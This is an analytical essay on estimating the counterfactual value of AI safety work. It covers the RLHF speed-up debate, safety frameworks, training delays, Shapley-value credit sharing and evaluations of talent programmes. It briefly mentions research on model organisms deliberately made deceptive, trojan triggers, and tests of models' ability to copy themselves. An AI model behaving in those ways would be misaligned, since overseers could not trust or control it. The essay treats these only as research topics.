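A small chance that nobody else would ever find the method can outweigh all of this. Suppose that chance is 10%, that someone else would otherwise find the method three months later, and that the method is ready at the start of the five years. The work then matters in 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 5% = 14.5% of cases, almost three times the 5% without that chance. Someone evaluating a project may learn more by estimating the chance that nobody else would do it than by estimating the typical delay.

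The formula often assigns little direct value to past work. If others would have found a method by 2020, and no AI system needed it before then, finding it earlier did not directly prevent any harm. This applies to much early safety research, because the systems of the time could not have caused a catastrophe. The value of that research has to come from what it made possible later.

### Results that lead to other results

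*Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, a forum thread, contains a simple model of how the value of making a discovery early builds up. In the model, important discoveries arrive once a year in a fixed order, and each is worth $1 billion a year. Someone who makes next year's discovery this year moves the whole sequence forward by a year, so the world always has one more discovery than it would have had, which is worth an extra $1 billion every year.

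The same reasoning applies to a series of safety results. Suppose four results would arrive after one, two, three and four years, and each removes one point of risk if it is ready in time. Bringing only the first forward by three months averts 0.05 points, as before. If the other three also arrive three months sooner, the total is 0.2 points. In practice, later results may have to wait for bigger models or more staff. If each result is sped up by only half as much as the one before it, the total is about 0.09 points.

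Safety research can also speed up AI development. A method that makes AI products more useful may bring T forward, which leaves less time for all other safety work. If, as McAleese guesses, a year of alignment research lowers the risk by one percentage point, each lost day adds roughly 27 microdooms. Losing a day in 2018 probably mattered less than losing one now, because far fewer people were working on safety then.

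### Which work would others have done?

Companies have more reason to develop methods that improve their products than to pay for abstract theory, publicise awkward warnings or submit to independent tests. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) checked part of this claim by categorising 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024.

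The largest group, 39%, studied better ways to train models on human feedback, which also makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to offend. Only 3% concerned "safety by design", meaning AI whose safety rests on proofs or on principles other than today's training methods. One paper studied model organisms, which are simple models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise misaligned. None was mainly about dangers from several AI systems interacting. Delaney and colleagues expected companies' incentives to stay weak in these last three areas. A company that builds a deceptive model may alarm the public and invite regulation, and a court may be more likely to find it negligent if it knew about the danger.

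Interpretability, the study of how models work inside, fits the pattern less well because it made up 24% of the companies' papers despite its less direct commercial use. Companies may study it partly because of rules that require them to explain automated decisions. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that interpretability was also the largest topic among 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025, at 35% of the total. Many researchers inside and outside the companies might therefore produce the same results as a newcomer to interpretability.

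Companies do a good deal of testing themselves. Evaluations made up 11% of the papers that Delaney and colleagues counted, and *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes corporate research as focused on alignment and pre-release testing. But a company can't supply a test by someone with no stake in the result. Such tests seem to be rare, since *Whose Safety?* found that only 0.4% of safety papers, about nine, audit a system.

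These counts are weak evidence of what companies would have done if outsiders had stopped. Companies keep some research private, and Delaney and colleagues' search missed some relevant DeepMind papers on multiple AI systems because of their titles or their first authors' employers. The counts also end in July 2024. They include no papers on control (limiting the harm that a misaligned AI could do), but Delaney and colleagues did not list control among the areas where incentives would stay weak.

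Work that nobody else wants to do may also have little value. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute promoted theoretical research on agents for years, then moved away from it because it no longer expected significant results in time. This kind of research may have a long Δ and a very small R.

People may also ignore a warning for years. The forum thread on discoveries gives the example of Gregor Mendel, whose laws of heredity other scientists neglected for decades, until several of them found the same laws independently. Mendel was far ahead of everyone else but may have changed little. The arrival date in the formula should therefore be when people start to use a result, which can be much later than publication.

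It is also hard to know how close rivals were to the same result. They may abandon nearly finished work when someone else publishes first, so a discovery can look unique when it was only a few months ahead. One suggestion in the thread is to ask the discoverer's peers whether they were close, although some may be too gracious to say so. For AI safety, most of the available testimony comes from people defending or criticising their own side's record.

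### Training on human feedback

The most disputed case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict which outputs they prefer, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second rates highly. Paul Christiano and colleagues demonstrated the modern form in 2017 with systems that played Atari games. OpenAI finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019 and used the method in ChatGPT in 2022.

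Others had already published ideas similar to RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an earlier method called TAMER, in which people scored a system's actions one after another and the system learned to predict the scores. Another method, COACH, appeared at about the same time or soon after. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano agrees that somebody would have developed RLHF eventually. He thinks John Schulman's team, which he credits with building ChatGPT, would have used it or something equally good.

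Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He argued that Schulman was motivated by safety, and that the only other leading company with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. Habryka also complained of a double standard. Researchers had told him that their work on RLHF would probably not have happened without them, but when he raised its harms, its defenders called it inevitable. Nobody in the exchange gave a date by which others would have done the same work.

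Christiano defends the work by arguing that researchers can't study the harder problems well until they have built the basic solution and seen how it fails. Several proposals for supervising AI systems more capable than people, such as having two systems debate in front of a human judge, use the same techniques. But he thinks the best argument against the work's impact is that researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on something that worked on small models. He had expected the later methods to start working on models about a hundredth of the size they turned out to need. In the series of results above, the first result came early, but the next one couldn't come until models were bigger.

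The critics mainly object that RLHF made AI more profitable and so sped up its development. Christiano guesses that all his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 brought powerful AI forward by a few days, and that releasing ChatGPT brought it forward by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT brought it forward by 8 to 16 weeks, based on roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF.

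Christiano and Habryka disagreed about how much RLHF had improved ChatGPT. Christiano cited comparisons showing only modest differences between two OpenAI models, one trained on good examples and the other with RLHF. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. Habryka cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was apparently trained without RLHF and behaved so badly that he called it "economically unviable". Another commenter blamed Bing's behavior on poor training, because older models without RLHF did not repeat themselves as Bing did. Bing is therefore weak evidence of RLHF's effect, and so is the comparison of OpenAI's two models, which may have differed in other ways.

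At 27 microdooms per day, Christiano's estimate of a few days amounts to about 80 microdooms of added risk. Half of Habryka's estimate, or four to eight weeks, amounts to about 770 to 1,500. The largest of these figures is only 0.15 percentage points. If RLHF and the research that followed it lowered risk by more than that, the work was worth doing, but nobody has measured that benefit.

One commenter argued that Christiano's work was at best neutral, because if RLHF was inevitable he had achieved nothing, and if it wasn't he had done harm by advancing AI. Christiano replied that doing things sooner is the main effect of most science and engineering. He is right, but this doesn't settle whether his work's impact was positive. If RLHF was inevitable, his work made a difference for a shorter time, which reduces both the good and the harm it did.

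### Safety frameworks and dangerous-capability tests

In early 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, tested versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for the ability to copy themselves and acquire resources. It also promoted the idea that companies should commit in advance to stronger protections once their models reach certain dangerous abilities. Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

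The first three frameworks came out within eight months, which may mean that all three companies were about to write one anyway. In that case, METR and Anthropic sped things up very little. But the second and third companies may have acted because the first did. The British government also asked companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so some would probably have published something without METR. We can't tell which explanation is right from the order of publication, but drafts and internal messages from 2023 might help.

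No AI system caused a catastrophe during those eight months, so if the gap was that short, having the frameworks early prevented nothing directly. The frameworks' content may matter more than their timing. Without METR, companies might have written policies about offensive output and privacy, and taken years to add tests for dangerous abilities.

The idea has since spread to companies with no particular history in AI safety. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Amazon's framework, in which the company promises to support academic research on alignment. But such a promise is easy to make, and Amazon might have funded the research anyway. Campaigners for a halt to AI development think the frameworks did harm, because they made it seem that companies could keep building more powerful models responsibly. If a halt was politically possible in 2023, that harm could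 be far larger than any benefit from eight months of earlier testing, but the objection is much weaker if a halt wasn't possible.

### Early warnings and the founding of the laboratories

Eliezer Yudkowsky began writing about AI risk in the early 2000s, and Bostrom's book brought the subject to a wider public. The general idea was already familiar from science fiction, and futurists such as Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec had predicted when computers would overtake people. But prominent AI researchers were not about to issue the same warning. *Superintelligence 29* quotes Andrew Ng, then Baidu's chief scientist, comparing work on the problem to fighting overpopulation on Mars. Without Yudkowsky and Bostrom, a detailed case for taking the risk seriously would probably have arrived years later.

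The same ideas also helped create the companies that now build the most powerful AI. Delaney and colleagues note that reducing large-scale AI risks was an important motive for founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Yudkowsky helped connect founders with funders. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 experts, held in 2023 and early 2024. When they were asked about the field's mistakes, one of the most common answers was support for these companies and the race that resulted. But the experts did not agree on any single mistake, and none of them came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which several criticised.

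One forum estimate is that without Yudkowsky, Bostrom or anyone in their place, AI progress in 2025 would have been six months to a year behind, with less attention to safety. If each year of speed-up adds one percentage point of risk, this one would have added 0.5 to 1 point. But this calculation assumes that safety researchers would have used the extra time, and without the early warnings there would have been few of them.

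David Manheim makes a similar argument by imagining a history in which Yudkowsky never spoke to Bostrom or to the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI, and none of the three companies exists. Google, Microsoft and several Chinese laboratories develop language models slowly and sell them as dull office software. Nobody discusses catastrophic risk. Chips keep improving for other reasons, so when companies finally notice that larger models work much better, they can scale up very quickly. By 2028 they have nearly caught up with a fast forecast for our world, but have done almost no safety research.

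Manheim says the story is not evidence. Its ending depends largely on two assumptions. The first is that chips improve almost as fast without large AI companies to buy them. If they don't, the world without those companies gains several years. The second is that nobody else would have raised the alarm in time. One commenter suggested that harm to chatbot users might have prompted public concern, but conceded that this was unlikely. Manheim argued that engineers often solve practical problems without any philosophy behind them, so they would fix failures one at a time and not prepare for more powerful systems.

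If both assumptions hold, founding the safety-minded companies probably helped, because the alternative was a later and faster race that nobody was prepared for. If both fail, the founders gave up years that others would have used well. In either case, the early warnings look better than the companies, since a warning could have led people to study the risk without also starting a company to build the technology.

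### What does a six-week delay buy?

A company can also try to increase the time available. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic would delay its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks.

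The next day, the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 6% of its length (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic can keep improving its methods while the training run waits. Lifland thinks the model behind the estimate slightly underestimates the effect.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. These waits cause more delay because they apply to one model after another. Lifland estimates that 14-day waits throughout the period of rapid progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds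 that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. During each wait, researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result is not an independent check on Lifland's estimates.

The table values these delays, and the speed-ups discussed above, at 27 microdooms per day.

| Event | Estimated by | Shift in arrival of powerful AI | Change in risk, in microdooms |
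|---|---|---|---|
| Work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | Christiano | A few days earlier | +80 |
| Release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1 to 4 weeks earlier | +190 to +770 |
| Release of ChatGPT | Habryka | 8 to 16 weeks earlier | +1,500 to +3,100 |
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | Lifland | 2 to 3 days later | −55 to −80 |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Lifland | 2 to 4 weeks later | −380 to −770 |
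| 60-day wait for every new model | Gould and Bostock | 126 days later | −3,500 |

The estimated value of each day of delay could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. In Gan's main scenario, where the risk starts at 75% and safety researchers have much better AI to help them, an extra day at the beginning averts about 960 microdooms. At that rate, Anthropic's delay would avert 1,900 to 2,900.

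Competition could reduce the benefit of a delay. If another company is only a day behind, a three-day delay at Anthropic postpones the danger by one day. The AI Futures Project wants a much longer slowdown under an international agreement, and doubts that one or two extra years would be enough to learn how to align superintelligent AI. It sees some value in practising short delays, which could make longer ones easier to carry out.

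### Will AI systems soon redo today's work?

AI could greatly shorten the time before somebody else duplicates a result. For example, suppose a safety project would take a team a year, starting now. If the team doesn't do it, and AI systems start on it a year from now and work ten times as fast, the result arrives about five weeks late. If the result is equally likely to be needed at any time over five years, the chance that it is needed during those five weeks is only about 2%.

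But the period in which AI can do research so quickly may also be the most dangerous one. If there is a 50% chance that the result will be needed within the six months after the team would have finished, the same five-week gap matters about 10% of the time. If AI speeds up safety and capabilities research equally, Δ and W shrink by the same proportion and the value of being early stays the same. The more AI speeds up safety research relative to capabilities research, the less valuable today's safety work is.

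There is good evidence that AI already speeds up part of the work. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) cites surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimated how much faster AI made their coding. Their estimates rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. Staff probably exaggerate, as the post acknowledges, but the increase would still be real unless they began to exaggerate much more. The post estimates that the extra speed now doubles every five months. At that rate, going from a 4-fold speed-up to the 20-fold one that the post associates with fully automated coding would take about 13 months.

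However, coding is only part of research. If it is 40% of the work, a 4-fold speed-up in coding makes the whole project only 1.4 times as fast. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* that those companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research." The signatories are well placed to know, but their statement reports a belief and gives no test results.

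The most direct evidence on this question in safety research comes from an experiment by Chen and colleagues. AI agents fixing faults in small models beat the best human ideas within hours, and they did no better when they started from one of those ideas. For well-defined faults like these, a person who finds a fix today may be only months ahead of an AI system, and the fix may not even help that system find the next one.

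An early start is more valuable for the work that the experiment left to people, such as choosing the faults and the tests, because AI systems can't reliably judge their own success on poorly defined problems. It also helps with work that takes time however clever the researchers are, such as following a deployed system for a year or persuading companies to accept outside testers. AI systems will redo today's safety work only if somebody gives them the computing power and assigns them the task, and a company in a race may prefer to use them to build its next model.

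## Who gets the credit when many people contribute?

A safety result usually needs someone to fund the work, someone to do it, and often someone to train or supervise that person. Each estimate so far describes what would change if one of these contributors dropped out. This works for a single decision, but the estimates for different people can't be added together.

Suppose a funder pays a founder to start an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the organisation averts 10 microdooms. Nobody else would have funded or started it. The organisation would not exist without the funder, so the funder's counterfactual impact is 10 microdooms. The founder's is also 10, for the same reason. Adding the two figures double counts the impact, giving 20 microdooms, or 200% of what they achieved together.

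The total can also be too low. If three researchers develop a method that any two of them could have finished, each researcher's counterfactual impact is zero. Philosophers call a result like this overdetermined. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives the example of calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented at roughly the same time. Dividing each person's impact by the number of contributors would correct the total for the funder and founder, but not for Newton and Leibniz, whose counterfactual impacts are both zero.

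### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a rule whose shares always add up to the total. Imagine that the contributors join a project one at a time, and each gets credit for whatever their arrival adds. A person's Shapley value is their average credit over every possible order of joining:

share of person i = sum over all groups S without i of [s! × (n − s − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

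Here v(S) is what group S would achieve without the others, s is the number of people in S, and n is the number of contributors. The factor with the factorials is the chance that exactly the people in S have joined before i.

With a funder and a founder, whoever joins second completes the project and gets all the credit in that order. Each is second in one of the two possible orders, so each gets half on average. With the three researchers, the method becomes possible when the second one joins, so that researcher gets all the credit. Each is second in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a third on average.

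The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing credit that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable people get equal shares, people who never add anything get nothing, and a person's share of two separate projects combined is the sum of their shares of each.

A larger example has a funder, a training programme, a mentor and a researcher. Nothing happens unless both the funder and the researcher take part. The two of them alone would avert 2 microdooms. Adding the training programme raises this to 5, adding the mentor instead raises it to 8, and adding both raises it to 15.

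| Contributor | Counterfactual impact, in microdooms | Shapley value, in microdooms |
|---|---|---|
| Funder | 15 | 5 |
| Researcher | 15 | 5 |
| Mentor | 10 | 3 |
| Training programme | 7 | 2 |
| Total | 47 | 15 |

The contributors can join in 24 possible orders. The training programme joins last in six of them and adds 7 microdooms each time (15 − 8). In two others it joins third, after the funder and the researcher, and adds 3 (5 − 2). In the remaining 16 it adds nothing, because the funder or the researcher has not yet joined. Its average contribution is (6 × 7 + 2 × 3) ÷ 24 = 2 microdooms.

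### The case for sharing credit

Sempere's main argument is that people who each maximise their own counterfactual impact can do less good together than they could have. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. One project costs $2,000 and does 15 units of good, while two smaller ones each cost $1,000 and do 10 units. If Alice expects Bob to give to the large project, her gift to it adds 15 units, compared with 10 elsewhere. Bob reasons the same way, so they achieve 15 units when they could have achieved 20. If they had compared Shapley values, they would have funded the two small projects, because each donor would get credit for 10 units for a small project and only 7.5 for the large one.

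Sharing responsibility also removes a common excuse for doing harm. Sempere imagines ten people who each release a copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, where the first release does all the damage. Each can say that the other nine would have released it anyway, so their own counterfactual harm is zero. The Shapley value assigns each person a tenth of the damage. An AI company uses the same excuse when it builds a dangerous system because its rivals are about to do so.

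### Does a share of the credit help with a decision?

Suppose Bob has already given his $1,000 to the large project and can't get it back. Alice can either complete that project, which would produce 15 units of good, or fund a small one, which would produce 10. If she compared her 7.5-unit share of the large project with the small project's 10 units, she would choose the small one, and the total good produced would be 5 units lower.

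Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) lists crediting each person with an equal share of the total benefit as the first of five "mistakes in moral mathematics". In one case, a rescue would save 100 lives but needs all four people who could help, and one of them could instead save 50 people alone. An equal share of the rescue is only 25 lives, so counting shares favors leaving, even though 50 more people would die as a result. In another case, four rescuers are enough to save 100 miners, and a fifth could either join them or save ten other people elsewhere. Joining would give the fifth person a share of 20 lives, but the miners would survive anyway, so going elsewhere would save ten more people. Parfit's rule is to choose the act that leads to the most total benefit, whatever part other people play in it.

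Defenders of the Shapley value can reply that a proper calculation includes what people could do on their own. In the rescue that needs four people, any smaller group that includes the person with the alternative can save 50 lives. That person's Shapley value is then 62.5 lives if they join the rescue and 50 if they leave, so they should join. But with the values of the smaller groups fixed, the person's share rises by exactly a quarter of any increase in the total. It therefore exceeds 50 only when the total does, and they could have made the same decision by comparing 100 lives with 50. In Alice's case, the proper calculation treats Bob's gift as part of the circumstances. Alice is then the only participant, so her Shapley value equals her counterfactual impact.

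*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026), a blog post, argues that individual impacts need not add up to the total. It replies to the philosopher Leif Wenar, who had asked whether a donor deserves all the credit for saving a child whose mother chose to use the bed net. The post also denies that counterfactual reasoning leads groups astray. Suppose each of the four rescuers could save 50 people alone, for a total of 200, but together they would save only 100. Joining is right only for a rescuer who knows that the other three will join regardless, because leaving would then cut the total from 100 to 50.

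That is correct for each rescuer, but together the four save 100 people when they could have saved 200. None of them can fix this alone, so they need to talk to one another. Parfit had already added a rule for this case, which says that people who have done the best they can, given what others do, should also ask whether they could persuade the group to do something better. A commenter on the post thought Wenar was asking how to divide credit fairly, which is a different question from how to act.

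### Who counts as a participant?

Shapley values depend on how the evaluator lists the participants. In the example with four contributors, if the evaluator counts the funder as two necessary participants, a donor and a grantmaker, their combined credit rises from 5 to 7.4 microdooms and the researcher's falls from 5 to 3.7, although nobody has done anything differently. Sempere found the same problem in an example about a charity that reminds Indian parents to vaccinate their children. The charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one participant, and about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies.

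It can also be unclear what counts as a participant. The 2026 blog post points out that a donor who pays a person to deliver medicine has to share the credit with that person, but would not have to share it with a robot. As AI agents do more of the research, evaluators will more often have to decide whether to count them as participants.

People who do no work can also get credit. If an employer needs one of n equally good applicants who would otherwise be idle, the employer's share is n ÷ (n + 1), and the applicants split the rest equally. With three applicants, the employer gets 75% and each applicant gets 8.3%, including the two who are turned down. With seven, the shares are 87.5% and 1.8%. (Sempere gives 85.7% and 2.4%, which are the shares for six applicants.)

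Rival funders change a funder's share of the credit in the same way. Sempere imagines 500 projects, each slightly less valuable than the one before, and enough money for 450 of them. A single funder with all the money gets half the credit. If ten smaller foundations can together pay for 200 of the projects, the large funder's share falls to 8%, even though it still supplies more than half the money.

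An evaluator can address some of this by fixing the list of participants in advance, using the same level of detail for every project, and checking whether a different list would change the conclusion. This makes the shares comparable, but the list is still a convention.

Evaluators also rarely know what smaller groups of contributors would have achieved. Four contributors can form 16 groups, counting the empty one, and twenty can form more than a million. Almost none of these groups ever worked without the remaining contributors. In his work on funding thresholds, Sempere calls Shapley values for existential risk "even more impossible" than randomised trials. As a rough substitute, he suggests reducing an impact estimate in proportion to the number of people or steps the impact required. In the example with four contributors, dividing each counterfactual impact by four gives a total of 11.75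 microdooms instead of 15. That error is small compared with the other errors in these estimates, but the method still gives zero for overdetermined results.

### When several causes were each enough

In Parfit's own example of overdetermination, two people shoot a man at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed him, so neither shooter makes him worse off, given what the other does. In 1984 Parfit argued that each still acts wrongly, because they belong to a group that together causes harm. He defined the group as the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. But sometimes several groups tie for smallest. With the three researchers, any two could have prevented the result by staying at home, so there are three such groups.

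Other philosophers doubted that this was consistent with Parfit's rejection of shares. According to Petersson's *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004), Eggleston thought it committed Parfit to giving moral weight to mere participation. Petersson argues that it does not.

Parfit later changed his mind. In an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he wrote that "we never need to appeal to these effects". He now thought it was enough to judge each act by the results the person had reason to expect. He also thought sharing out a total was acceptable only when marginal and average effects were the same.

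This helps with the three researchers, who rarely know beforehand whether the other two will finish. Suppose each of the others has a 20% chance of dropping out. The third researcher makes the difference if exactly one of them does, which has a probability of 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%, so the expected impact of joining is about a third of the method's value. If each has only a 1% chance of dropping out, the expected impact is about 2% of that value, and the third researcher should probably work on something else.

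In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern propose another measure for overdetermined results. They define a person's degree of responsibility as 1 ÷ (N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that person's act became decisive. In an election won 6–5, every winning vote is decisive, so each winning voter has a degree of 1. In an 11–0 win, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6.

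Their measure also distinguishes people who caused a result from those who would have caused it otherwise. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's hits first, her degree of responsibility is 1/2 and Billy's is 0. The table applies the three measures to research.

| Situation | Counterfactual impact | Shapley value | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder and founder, both necessary | 100% each | 50% each | 1 each |
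| Three researchers, any two enough | 0 each | 33% each | 1/2 each |
| One team finishes just before an equally capable rival | About 0 each | 50% each | 1/2 for the first team, 0 for the rival |

Degrees of responsibility don't add up to a fixed total, so they must be adjusted before they can be used to divide a prize. They also depend on modelling choices. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) notes that Suzy's degree of responsibility changes with the alternatives the model allows. Still, *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that the measure broadly matches how people assign responsibility.

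### Very small effects

One person's contribution to AI safety can look too small to matter under any of these measures. Hazem's student averts about 0.4 microdooms, a difference nobody will ever notice. If the catastrophe is extinction, that still saves about 3,200 lives in expectation.

Parfit thought it was a mistake to ignore tiny chances when the stakes are very high. He used an estimate that one vote in a close American state had a one in 100 million chance of deciding a presidential election. With 200 million Americans at the time, the expected benefit of voting for the better candidate was twice the average benefit to each American if that candidate won. Voting was therefore worthwhile if that average benefit was more than half the burden of voting.

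Parfit made a similar argument about small benefits. In his example, a thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart, and a thousand thirsty men share the water equally. Each pint gives each man only a thousandth of a pint, perhaps too little to notice, but together the donors relieve the men's thirst. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees that people shouldn't ignore such effects, but finds Parfit's three main arguments "highly questionable". The hardest question in that debate is whether a pain can become less bad by an amount nobody can feel. This question mostly doesn't arise in AI safety, because a small reduction in the chance of catastrophe is still a real reduction.

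However, a small contribution matters only if it has a real effect. If the cart is already full, another pint of water only makes it overflow, so Parfit sees no reason to add it.

### Which measure suits which purpose?

The right measure for choosing an action is its expected counterfactual impact, including how other funders and colleagues with shared aims would respond. A student deciding whether to become a researcher shouldn't divide credit for the result among the funder, the mentor and the training programme. That would favour projects that need few other people, even when a larger project would avert more risk.

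A group that can plan together should compare the total results of its possible plans. Alice and Bob, for example, only need to compare 20 with 15. Shapley values are more useful when the participants can't agree on a plan, or when two funders both want a project and each would prefer the other to pay for it.

Reports to donors need more than one number. Suppose saving a life takes four organisations, each of which spends $5,000. Each can truthfully report that the life would have been lost without its $5,000, yet saving another life in the same way would cost $20,000. The EA Forum's reference page *Shapley values* recommends using Shapley values to adjust for this double counting. For donors deciding whether to give, a training programme could report what would have happened without it. It could also report its share of the total and list the other contributors. With only the first figure,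 a donor who added up the reports from the four contributors in the larger example would think the four had averted 47 microdooms instead of 15.

An advantage of using Shapley values to reward past work is that the payments never exceed the prize. The organiser should first exclude people who were available but did nothing, as Chockler and Halpern's measure does. To avoid rewarding luck, the organiser can also consider what people knew when they acted. Chockler and Halpern do this for blame by averaging a person's degree of responsibility over the situations that person thought possible. If ten marksmen fire and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows who, each marksman's degree of blame is 1/10.

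Parfit rejected the idea that a fixed amount of blame is divided among the people responsible. In his example, two murderers don't each deserve half the blame of a single murderer. Likewise, it may be sensible to charge each of the ten people who released GPT-2 for a tenth of the damage, but each may deserve as much blame as someone who released it alone.

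## Do training and field-building programmes work?

In the example with four contributors, we could calculate that the training programme averted 7 microdooms because the example specified what the others would have achieved without it. Real programmes have to find that out. They claim to lower the risk of catastrophe by helping participants start careers in AI safety, where they go on to do research or policy work. Organisers know how many people applied and attended. Many also ask graduates where they work, and a few track their publications. Nobody can observe the reduction in risk, but a programme could at least compare its graduates' careers with those of similar people who didn't attend.

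In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), an evaluation specialist new to the field examined 17 programmes and found that none had published such a comparison. Two programmes reported a response rate for the survey behind their results, and one reported a full cost per outcome. Donors have put at least $70 million into programmes of this kind.

### Counting research years

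The Center for AI Safety tried to estimate the missing comparison with two models in July 2023. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* covers students, and *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) covers working researchers. Both measure benefits in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is 2,000 hours of research, done now, by a scientist of average ability for the machine-learning community who is at peak productivity. The scientist must also work on something as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making models resist inputs designed to fool them. The models adjust all other work up or down from there:

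QARYs per participant = total over 60 years of (research time × role × ability × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI)

benefit = QARYs with the programme − QARYs without it

A professor counts as ten scientists, and an engineer or PhD student counts as a tenth of a scientist. Research on trojans, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, counts as ten times as relevant as research on adversarial robustness. Research done a year from now counts for 20% less than research done today, on the assumption that people who enter a young subfield early help it grow.

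In the student model's first, simple case, a $200,000 programme takes ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. They graduate in two years and work for 58, so each produces an expected 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs if the programme turns them towards adversarial robustness. Without it, they would do research irrelevant to safety, which counts as zero. The benefit is therefore 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per $1 million. If half of them would have chosen adversarial robustness anyway, the benefit would fall to 5.8 QARYs.

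The full models give these results:

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Competition to detect trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
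| Conference workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Conference social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| For comparison: one scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

The scientist in the last row produces 84 QARYs in one year because the model assumes ten times the average ability and work that is ten times as relevant, then subtracts 16% for time and productivity. A reader who ran the published code couldn't find the assumption of tenfold ability in it.

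The social is an estimated 74 times as cost-effective as the competition. Most of the difference comes from cost per person, which was about $15 for the social and $300 for the competition, a factor of 20. The mix of roles adds another factor of six, because the social drew more professors and the competition drew many engineers. The social had a slightly smaller effect on each attendee's research, which reduces its advantage by about a third.

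The low cost per person matters only because of another assumption, that an evening at a party changes people's later research almost as much as entering a competition does. In the model, the lasting shift for both is roughly 0.05 to 0.1 on a scale where adversarial robustness is 1. The social produced half a QARY for each of its roughly 300 attendees, counting anyone who stayed for more than five minutes. If the true shift was 0.0007 instead of 0.05, the social and the competition would be equally cost-effective, and no survey of attendees could distinguish between those two values.

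The relevance estimates came from asking practitioners what they believed participants worked on before and after the programme. The professional model's write-up acknowledges that this "is not a robust method" and recommends comparing participants' research records with those of a control group. According to the student model's write-up, switching from one plausible opinion about relevance to another could change a programme's result a thousandfold.

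The ranking of student programmes also depends on when AGI arrives. Discounting for time, productivity and people leaving AI cuts the results for professional programmes about 14-fold and the Atlas result about 70-fold, because high-school students start research much later. A 17-year-old who attended in 2023 might finish a PhD in about 2033, roughly when Hazem expects AGI. The models also leave out policy careers, so a student group that produced several good legislative staffers would get no credit for them.

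### What the programmes report

The most useful published results come from three organisations. BlueDot Impact runs short online courses for many people. ARENA runs a five-week course in London that teaches machine-learning engineering to about 30 people at a time. MATS gives its fellows 12 weeks of mentored research.

| Programme | People covered | Result | Part credited to the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
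| BlueDot, 2022 course, followed up in 2024 | 342 students | Share working on AI safety rose from 5% to 37% | 20 of the 105 extra people |
| MATS, 2024 survey | 72 alumni, 46% of those asked | 78% in alignment work | 78% said a publication "possibly" or "probably" depended on MATS |
| MATS, July–September 2025 survey | 123 alumni, response rate not given | Most work at AI safety organisations | No estimate |
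| ARENA, January–February 2026 | All 29 participants | 4 in hiring processes | 1 of the 4 |
| ARENA, May–June 2026 | All 26 who finished | 6 with safety jobs, 6 more in hiring processes | None of the jobs, 2 of the hiring processes |

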